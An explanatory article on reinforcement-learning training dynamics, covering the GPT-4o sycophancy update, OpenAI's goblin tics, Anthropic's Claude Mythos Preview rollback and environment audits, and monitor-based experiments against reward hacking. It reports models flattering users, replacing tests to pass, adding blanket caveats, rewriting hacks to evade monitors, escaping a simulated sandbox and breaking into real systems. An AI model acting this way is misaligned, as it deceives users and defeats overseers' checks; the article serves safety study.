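The table compares two possible alarm rules. The first raises an alarm in any run where entropy stays below 1.0 for 50 steps. The second raises one when entropy falls below half of the run's own baseline. The baseline is the first logged value, except in v5, where it is 0.73, the level at which entropy first seemed to settle.

| Run | Entropy | Outcome | Fixed alarm | Relative alarm |
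|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent v1 | 0.188 to 0.070 | Learning stalled | Yes | Yes |
| Search agent v5 | 0.73 to 0.64 | Best version | Yes | No |
| Single-update GRPO on maths | 0.25 to almost 0 | Accuracy rose from 21.2% to 50.1% | Yes | Yes |

The fixed alarm goes off in all three runs, so it cannot distinguish Verma's healthiest version from the one that collapsed. It would go off by step 50 of v1, before most of the decline, but only because the run began far below the threshold. Low starting values are not unusual; the model in *Revisiting Entropy* had an entropy of 0.3657 before training.

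A threshold of 1.0 can also be too low. Some of Verma's runs with a larger model on a different task reached entropies between 2.7 and 3.8, and such a run could lose more than half its entropy without setting off the alarm. Verma therefore advises against comparing entropy levels across tasks. Units also vary, since *ENVS* reports entropy in bits, which makes its figures 1.44 times as large as they would be with the natural logarithms used in the formulas above.

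The relative alarm separates v1 from v5, but it can go off late. If v1's entropy fell at a constant rate, the alarm would have gone off around step 200 of 250. It can also be a false alarm, as in the maths run, where entropy plunged in the first 50 steps and the model still more than doubled its accuracy. Cui and colleagues' results suggest that many ordinary runs would trigger it while improving fastest.

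Crossing a relative threshold is therefore a reason to run further checks before changing or stopping the training. A practical baseline is the model's entropy before training, measured on a fixed sample of training prompts. *Revisiting Entropy* measures this on 1,000 prompts and uses it as one of two entropy floors; the other is a fixed 0.2. When entropy falls well below the baseline, the developer can compare pass@64 and the number of distinct correct solutions with those of an earlier checkpoint. If neither has fallen and accuracy is rising, the policy is probably discarding mistakes or redundant wording. If both are falling and accuracy is flat, the policy is losing alternative solutions, and the developer should return to the earlier checkpoint and control entropy from there.

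An agent's behaviour may give an earlier warning than its reward. In four later runs that failed, Verma saw a jump in search turns per question about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma now treats 1.5 times a run's normal number of turns as a warning, but notes that this multiplier comes from those runs and may not suit others.

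## Two ChatGPT habits and the reward signals behind them

Search turns are easy to monitor if a developer thinks to count them, but ChatGPT has picked up two habits that OpenAI's routine checks did not count. In April 2025 an update made it flatter its users, and from late 2025 its answers mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI linked both habits to particular reward components, although its evidence is much stronger for the goblins.

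### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

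Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This rollback replaced a model already in public use, whereas Anthropic's rollback of Claude Mythos Preview undid three days of training.

OpenAI trains its chat models on rewards from many sources, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward component based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that they can favour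 agreeable answers.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That would be component imbalance, which can happen even when the primary signal's weight is unchanged. Suppose the primary component has a standard deviation of 1 within groups, and the other components combined have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are uncorrelated with it. The primary component's covariance share is then 80%. Adding another uncorrelated component with a standard deviation of 1 cuts that share to 44%.

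Testing each change separately can miss the problem. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a plain one, while one change raises the flattering answer's score by 0.7 and another raises it by 0.6. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores lower, by 0.3 or 0.4 points. With both, it scores 0.3 points higher, so training encourages flattery. OpenAI describes a similar pattern: each change looked beneficial alone, but the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

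### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. It also ran an *A/B test*, which gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response and later called that decision wrong.

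The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in these tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had just added thumbs ratings to the reward, so they were not a held-out measure. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would likely score well on them.

None of the offline evaluations used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not become part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

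After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users opt in to an early test phase, and publish the known limitations of each update. None of these commitments removes the thumbs reward or limits its influence.

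OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and says only that the changes "may have played a part". Its account does not give reward weights or component curves, identify the primary signal, or report a training run without the thumbs reward, which would be the most direct test. Component imbalance is therefore a plausible explanation, but outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

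### Where the goblins came from

The second habit built up slowly. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked for those words to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the overall level alarming.

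Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found they were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked for "playful use of language" and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

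The prompt could explain some of this, but it did not explain why mentions kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected its training and used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning runs. The comparison worked as follows:

1. Take outputs that the model produced for the same task during training.
2. Separate those that contain "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that don't.
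3. Compare the scores that each reward signal gave to the two sets. The difference is the signal's *uplift* for the words.
4. Repeat this for each dataset of tasks and look for signals whose uplift is consistently positive.

Matching outputs by task keeps differences in difficulty out of the comparison. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets.

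This figure is the share of datasets with a positive uplift. An uplift of 0.001 and an uplift of 1 would each count as one positive dataset, so the figure doesn't show how strongly the reward favoured goblins or what share of the outputs contained them. The website The Deep Feed (2026) misread it as the size of the preference, reporting that the reward model scored outputs with creature words "76.2% more favorably".

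OpenAI does not report the size of the uplift or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the words had no effect on the reward and each dataset were equally likely to come out either way, 16 or more of the 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly convincing evidence if the signal was chosen in advance, but less so if it was picked as the most striking of many. The concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses makes chance a much less likely explanation.

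The comparison also doesn't show whether the word "goblin" itself raised the reward. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward might favour that whole style. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again.

### How the habit outlived its reward

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, it tracked mentions during training with and without it. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although from a much lower level without the prompt. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, and nothing in the training method confines a change to the prompts where the reward applied.

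Supervised fine-tuning then spread the habit further. It trains a model to imitate example answers, which can include outputs from earlier models. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, and some of those answers became fine-tuning examples. A model trained on these examples is more likely to mention goblins even before its own reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

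OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions increased again over GPT-5.4 even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions, which changes what users see but doesn't remove the habit from the model's parameters.

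### Measuring what makes a trait spread

OpenAI's audit began after users had complained. Later in 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general approach to the same question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), measures which training pressures make a trait more common. The team tested it across different training pipelines and models. They focus mainly on misaligned traits, and argue that developers need to know which pressures produce them to address the root cause.

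A separate method, in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), shows what such a measurement can look like. It borrows from population genetics and predicts how a behaviour will spread from two things: how common it is after supervised fine-tuning and how well it scores under the reward. For each batch of GRPO training,

Δθ = κη · p · Ā

Here p is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, Ā is their mean advantage, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Δθ is the change in the behaviour's *log-weight*, so adding a fixed amount to θ always multiplies the behaviour's odds by the same factor. The update has the same form as the earlier policy-gradient update for a single token, with a behaviour in place of the token.

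Suppose rollouts with the behaviour score g standard deviations higher than the others in their group. The group mean already includes them, so their mean advantage is (1 − p)g, and the equation becomes

Δθ = κη · g · p(1 − p)

A rare behaviour therefore grows slowly at first. At p = 0.1% the push is about 0.001κηg, and at 1% it is about 0.01κηg. If fine-tuning on old outputs raises a tic from 0.1% to 1%, the next round of reinforcement learning strengthens it about ten times as fast, even if the reward favours it by the same amount. A loop like the one OpenAI describes would then accelerate from one model to the next.

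The equation uses the total reward, so by itself it would not point to the Nerdy component. But the total is a weighted sum, and its uplift splits up in the same way:

uplift of R = w₁ · uplift of r₁ + w₂ · uplift of r₂ + …

Dividing the total uplift by the standard deviation of R gives g. The table applies this to an invented reward with three components.

| Component | Weight | Uplift for "goblin" | Contribution |
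|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Personality | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.08 |

Here, training favours the word only because of the personality reward. Unlike the covariance share, the uplift measures how each component varies with one chosen trait. OpenAI's audit compared the same kind of uplift for each reward signal.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares predicted with actual reward gains across 318 post-training runs and finds that prevalence and advantage together predict changes more accurately than prevalence alone. Its population-genetics approach is consistent with one of OpenAI's observations about the goblins' spread, that the word became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. This would happen to a rare word if the same shift in log-weight applied in both cases.

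Uplift can still mislead, because changing one behaviour may change others. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) studies this using an equation from the genetics of breeding:

Δz̄ = Gβ

β measures the direct selection on each trait, G describes how the traits vary together, and Δz̄ is the resulting change in their averages. Breeders who select only for taller plants may also get larger leaves. In some of the reinforcement learning runs, answers grew longer even though the covariance alone suggested that they should get shorter. A calculation that also used the structure of the untrained policy correctly predicted whether answers would initially lengthen or shorten in all three settings tested.

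Measuring uplift has a similar limit in the goblin case. The Nerdy reward did not apply to samples without the Nerdy prompt, so its uplift there would be zero even as goblin mentions rose. A developer who checked only those samples would see the habit growing but find no reward behind it, so the measurement has to cover every condition in the training mix.

### Could the measurement have come earlier?

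This kind of decomposition could probably have pointed to the Nerdy reward during training, if OpenAI had kept each rollout's component scores and searched for the right words. It would have required a large but realistic number of outputs. If the words raise a component's score by a fifth of its standard deviation, a developer needs about 225 outputs containing them for that difference to be three times its standard error. That means about 225,000 outputs in total if the words appear in 0.1% of outputs, or 22,500 if they appear in 1%.

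Choosing which words to test is harder. A developer could screen the whole vocabulary, but testing 10,000 words at that threshold would produce about 13 false alarms. The developer could instead start with words whose use is rising quickly, then check whether one reward favours them across many datasets. Even a weak preference deserves attention if it appears in many of them. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model to study when models learn to reason about their reward, finds that an initially very rare reasoning pattern can come to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough.

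Word counts would not have caught the sycophancy, since a model can flatter people in many ways. A developer would need a grader that recognises flattery, and could then compare how each reward component scores flattering and plain answers to the same prompt. This would have tested OpenAI's explanation directly. If the thumbs reward scored flattering answers higher and the primary signal scored them lower, their weighted uplifts would show which had the larger effect.

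The table compares what different measurements would probably have shown if OpenAI's explanations are right.

| Measurement | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | Little, because it can rise as flattery spreads | Little, because the effect is tiny |
| Average of each component | Possibly a weaker primary signal and a rising thumbs reward | A Nerdy reward that improves as intended |
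| Covariance share | The primary signal losing influence | Nothing unusual |
| Word frequencies | Little | A sharp rise in a few words |
| Uplift on matched outputs | Which rewards favour flattery | Which reward favours the words |

In the GPT-4o case, the suspected fault was in the balance between reward components, so a developer could look for it without knowing how it would affect the model's behaviour. The goblin preference was inside a single component, and could be there even if that component had exactly the influence its designer intended. Suppose the Nerdy reward initially averages 0.70, with answers that mention goblins scoring 0.90 and the rest 0.696. If goblin answers go from 2% to 10% of the total, the average rises only to 0.716, which looks like ordinary progress towards a more playful style.

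The remedies differ as well. Restoring the primary signal's influence might have been enough to stop the flattery, even with the thumbs reward in place. Lowering the Nerdy reward's weight would have slowed the spread of the goblins, but it would also have weakened the playful style that OpenAI wanted, and the reward would still have favoured the creatures.

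## Claude Mythos Preview: three days of training undone

OpenAI traced the goblins to their source only after the habit had reached the public. Anthropic caught two unwanted habits in Claude Mythos Preview while the model was still in training, and undid the training that had produced them. It later released the model to a small set of customers.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic returned to a version from before the model learned these habits, losing three days of training, then changed the training environments and resumed. An *environment* is a task together with the files and tools the model can use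 and the code that scores the result.

### Why notes and caveats could pay

If another model grades the work and reads the whole response, a note to the reviewer can affect the score. For example, the model being trained might add a code comment saying that a failing test is unrelated to its change. If such notes raise the reward on tasks that mention a reviewer, training makes them more common there, and they can spread to tasks where they don't raise the reward. Anthropic describes the notes as this kind of unwanted generalisation. The goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt in a similar way.

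Adding caveats can increase a model's reward because an honesty reward has to penalise false claims that the model states with confidence. For example, an answer might contain ten claims, two of them false. One hypothetical rule deducts a point for each false claim without a caveat. A second makes the same deduction and also deducts 0.25 points for each true claim with a caveat.

| Caveats in the answer | First rule | Second rule |
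|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 |
| On three claims, one of them false | −1 | −1.5 |
| On three claims, both false ones included | 0 | −0.25 |
| On all ten claims | 0 | −2 |

Under the first rule, a model can get the best possible score by putting a caveat on every claim, even if it doesn't know which claims are doubtful. This makes the answer less useful, because the reader can no longer use the caveats to decide what to check. The second rule penalizes putting caveats on everything as much as leaving them out entirely.

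Reward curves would not show this problem. Under the first rule, the honesty reward rises from −2 to 0 as blanket caveats spread, which looks like improvement. The problem is obvious to anyone who reads a few transcripts in which the model hedges on things it plainly knows. A developer can then measure it, for example by tracking the number of caveats per answer or the share of responses that address a reviewer the prompt never mentioned.

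### What a saved checkpoint makes possible

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model's parameters, usually stored with whatever else the training program needs to continue from that point. A developer can find out when a habit began by giving the same prompts to successive checkpoints and counting how often the habit appears. Saving a checkpoint every two hours produces 36 in three days. If the habit only grows over time, a developer who tests the middle checkpoint and keeps halving the remaining range will find the start in about six tests.

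Returning to an earlier checkpoint discards everything the model learned afterwards, including useful skills. It also leaves the cause in place. If the environments had still rewarded blanket caveats, the model would probably have learned them again, so Anthropic had to change the environments too. The other option is to keep the current model and penalise the habit whenever a monitor detects it, but this may teach the model to evade the monitor. The coding experiments in the next section test this risk.

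A rollback can't remove habits the model learned before the chosen checkpoint. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the direct effects of reward hacking on Mythos Preview but not eliminated them.

### From a few classifiers to every environment

Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. Since that model, it has been building tools to monitor what its models learn in reinforcement learning. It began with a handful of classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "reward hack" and "normal". The system grew into an automated review of all environments before and during training runs.

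According to the April update, the check before training looks for ways to cheat and for prompts whose instructions don't match what the reward encourages. Anthropic has not measured how well this check works, and knows that it missed some flawed environments. During training, monitors read the rollouts. The same tools filter the examples used for supervised fine-tuning.

Anthropic tested a key part of the rollout monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking. It flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough for Anthropic to rate them as a severe issue if they appeared in training. The misses included:

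- Doing only the part of a task that affects the grade.
- Stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepts it.
- Trying to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor classed as inefficient.
- A hack that the prompt itself described as allowed.

The first two are hard to spot because each step can look like ordinary work. The 90% figure also covers only hacks that Anthropic already knew to test for, and a monitor may do worse on new ones.

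Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. After up to 50 edits, with the monitor's reasoning visible to the model, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against these monitors, but the result is also a good reason to keep avoiding such training.

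By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each one that the monitors flagged, and human review is harder to expand than automated checks, which can grow with the available computing power.

### The April freeze

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software that runs them. Every reward and environment must now follow a shared specification. The teams that owned environments used the pause to test and repair them, while the monitoring teams rebuilt the review process. Each repaired environment then needed a new certification before it could enter another training run.

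During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, misconfiguration and broken tasks. It reinstated them only after repairs. The figure doesn't measure how often the model cheated during training, because some of these flaws may never have led to a hack and some environments may have supplied few rollouts.

A broken task can teach a model to cheat as well as waste compute. If no honest attempt can succeed, most groups give no training signal. But if one rollout in a group of eight cheats and passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven honest failures −0.38. Nearly everything the model learns from that task then comes from cheating. This fits Anthropic's finding that environments which allow cheating, or which the model can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned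 behaviour.

Anthropic admits that its review still let flawed environments through. Some went undetected. Monitors correctly flagged others, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Wrongly dismissed flags can leave more flawed environments in training than the monitor misses, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 sound ones. Half of its 180 flags are then false alarms, which may make reviewers too quick to dismiss flags. If they dismiss one in five of the true flags, 18 flawed environments stay in training, in addition to the 10 the monitor missed. In this case, improving review would help more than improving detection. A developer can measure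 the problem by giving a sample of dismissed flags to a second reviewer and recording how often the two disagree.

### Rewards that could read the model's reasoning

The freeze was also a response to a fault that would not have appeared on any reward curve. Before answering, Claude writes out its reasoning in a *chain of thought*, which monitors can read for signs of cheating. Anthropic tries to keep this text from affecting the reward, because if a grader lowers the score whenever a plan to cheat appears in the reasoning, the model can learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway.

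In April, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved graphical computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

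Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). Its main complaint was that this had happened before. A separate error had affected a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes near the end of training, and Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. It estimated that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check on new environments would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

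The simpler of the two tests Redwood suggests is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward functions receive. If a share s of episodes is exposed, the chance of finding at least one in n samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance of finding one in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
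| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

The calculation supports Redwood's claim about the 8% error, provided the person reading the samples knows to look for reasoning. It also shows why the earlier error, which Redwood estimates affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, was harder to find.

A program can run the second test automatically by changing only the reasoning in a finished rollout and scoring the rollout again. If the score changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same text twice, the reasoning is affecting the reward. The result depends on the edit, because adding an admission of cheating might change the score even if rewording a sentence doesn't. A log of the exact inputs to each reward function is more complete, since it shows what the grader received even when the score stays the same.

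Readers disagreed about how much harm the error did. In the comments on GreaterWrong's copy of the post, one argued that the reasoning would not have mattered in these tasks, because the reward depends only on whether the model completes the task. Others replied that a grading model could easily penalise a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic says that in some cases the exposure reached preference models, which score how good a response seems. This partly supports the reply.

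Anthropic's August post doesn't name Redwood, but it accepts much of the substance of its criticism. It traces the leak to several misconfigurations and says the investigation exposed other problems in code that had grown messy over time. The rebuilt system includes technical safeguards against accidentally training on the reasoning. A shared specification should help, because one piece of code can then control what every reward receives, and each team no longer has to remember to remove the reasoning.

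The leak continued in some later models. A commenter on GreaterWrong cites 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and a much smaller exposure for Opus 4.8. The trading platform Webull, summarising a later Anthropic report, reports an estimate of at least 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and says new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%. At that level, a check of 100 samples would usually find nothing, so Anthropic would need automated tests to confirm it had met that target.

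Redwood also praised Anthropic for disclosing the error, and noted that the company's risk assessment did not rely much on the model's reasoning being readable. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses the same mistake at OpenAI, which found that graders had read the reasoning in some of its training.

### Training on 80 flawed environments

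Anthropic published its August post after disclosing that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic suspects that its work on environments prevented worse incidents and that gaps in that work contributed to these break-ins.

To see what flawed environments can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real ones. In some, monitors had caught a model cheating during a training run, while in others a quality review had found a way to cheat. Anthropic then put the trained model through simulated scenarios, some based on recent security incidents, in which another language model produced the results of its actions.

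The trained model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm for them. It broke out of its simulated sandbox, the closed-off computer system meant to contain it, and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. In some tests it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

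Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. A further comparison with a model trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would strengthen that evidence, because it would separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of more practice at pursuing a score.

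The experiment gives developers a reason to look for flawed environments, but it doesn't measure how much Anthropic's monitoring helped. A production run without monitoring would mix flawed environments with many sound ones, which might weaken the effect. The production models also differ from the experimental one in other ways. Anthropic reports that training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking, so these may explain part of the difference. Monitors or reviewers had found all 80 flaws, so the experiment provides little evidence about the kinds of flaw they miss.

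In September, Anthropic published a closer study of the break-ins, which found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. The same biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

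The study also found that Anthropic's new offline monitors, which review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the worst of the incidents because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor can rely on it. A monitor could check the reasoning against the model's actions and tool outputs. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them those outputs without the earlier context.

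### Outside checks

Nearly all the evidence about the rollback, the freeze and the 80 environments comes from Anthropic. The company has disclosed embarrassing failures, which makes its account more credible, but outsiders can't check how many environments were flawed or how much the repairs improved training.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but made no redactions. A review on those terms can test Anthropic's reasoning, but it can't independently confirm what happened in training.

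METR's separate investigation of the break-ins has wider access. Under the agreement that Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. The investigation is about the incidents, so it would cover the training environments only if METR traces the causes back to them.

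## Coding experiments in which a detector's verdict changes the training

A developer who finds reward hacking during a run can return to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The developer can also keep training and either penalise the rollouts a monitor flags or leave them out of the update. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the last two options on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

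### A model that replaces its own tests

The main environment uses medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. A program earns 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for being valid Python. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will check the program, but it does not mention a deliberate flaw in the environment. If a program defines its own function with that name, that function replaces the real tests, so a wrong solution can earn the full 3.5 points.

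In the first version of the experiment, from December 2025, the untrained model replaced the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. During GRPO training, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of its answers to test problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the tests. The same model trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

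The team tried four kinds of monitor:

- *Ground truth* runs the real tests and is always right. It exists only because the researchers planted the flaw themselves.
- *Degraded ground truth* flips some of those verdicts at random, for example to make the monitor 90% or 70% accurate.
- A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes.
- A *judge* is another language model that reads the prompt and the answer.

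Training either penalizes a flagged rollout or *screens* it by removing it from the advantage calculation and the reward-based update. The table shows the advantages in a hypothetical group with one correct answer, one hack and two wrong answers, with a penalty of 3 points.

| Rollout | No monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Hack | 1.00 | −0.58 | Left out |
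| Wrong (each) | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

The penalty makes the hack less likely, while screening only stops training from reinforcing it. But if the group contains no correct answer, a penalty of 3 points leaves the hack with 0.5, the same as a wrong answer. The group then has zero signal, so training does nothing to discourage the hack. A larger penalty would discourage it, but would also do more damage when the monitor flags an honest answer.

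### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

With the ground-truth monitor, penalties held the hacking rate at about 0% and screening held it at 0.9%. Both methods also produced more correct solutions than training without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Hacking rose gradually under screening because the monitor did not flag correct answers that also replaced the tests, and the model kept producing them.

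Penalties also did better with the imperfect monitors. The probe penalty eliminated hacking, whereas one of the three runs that used the probe for screening learned to hack. The judge penalty gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used the judge for screening learned to hack. At the same monitor accuracy, however, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties, a useful gain when the untrained model solved only about 12% of the test problems.

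In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the hack, then removes it after training. The developer hopes the model will learn to hack only when told to. This method needs no monitor during training. In these experiments, some inoculated models rarely hacked without the instruction, but others hacked almost all the time. The prompt that protected best against hacking also reduced correct solutions the most.

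### Why a monitor's accuracy can mislead

For the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps and repeated every experiment ten times. Penalties from a standard probe or judge now failed in most runs. Models trained with the judge penalty solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe penalty solved slightly fewer.

The change in the probe's result probably has much to do with its training data. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of hacks like this one, while the new one was trained on general examples of deception and similar behaviour. When the team trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs and repeated those runs, the model did not hack in any of them. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but it became less reliable as training went on.

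A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Ground-truth labels degraded to 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher accuracy. A real monitor's errors follow patterns that the policy can learn to exploit, while the errors in the degraded labels are random. Two judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, had almost the same accuracy before training (85.2% and 85.7%), but the models trained with them solved 19.4% and 12.7% of the test problems, respectively.

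Whether a penalty works also depends on how often the model can succeed honestly. Suppose the monitor catches a share q of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, the penalty is P, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability p. The average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − qP

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − fP

With a monitor that is 90% accurate on both hacks and honest attempts and a penalty of 3, a hack earns an average reward of 0.8. An honest attempt earns an average of 1.25 if the model solves 35% of problems, which was roughly its success rate when hacking usually broke out. But hacking still earns more on problems the model solves less than 20% of the time.

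Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. The model hacked in all ten runs on the standard problems but in only six of ten on an easier set, where hacking also started about 70 steps later on average. Before training, it solved 20% of the standard problems and 49% of the easier ones. Hacking probably fell because a hack gains little advantage in a group where most answers already earn full marks.

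Wong and colleagues measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. In runs where this value was higher, the model hacked less, but if the monitor was a probe, the model also showed more signs of learning to evade the probe. Penalties worth half the correctness reward did not stop hacking. When the penalty was scaled to the monitor's score and worth up to twice the correctness reward, 40% of runs deteriorated until almost all the model's answers were wrong. This is a case of component imbalance in which the monitor's penalty dominates the reward. The covariance share would measure the imbalance more directly than the average penalty does.

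### Medical answers and biographies

Wong and colleagues then tested their lessons on two tasks without unit tests. In the medical task, a patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer, or 0.5 for being wrong but agreeing with the patient. The model learned to agree with the patient too often, even though correct answers earned more points.

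In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. It earns up to 1 point each for detail (the number of factual claims, capped at 15), correctness (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports) and quality (another model's rating). The loophole is that detail counts double. The table gives average scores on test prompts, leaving out the doubling and a small penalty for overly simple writing.

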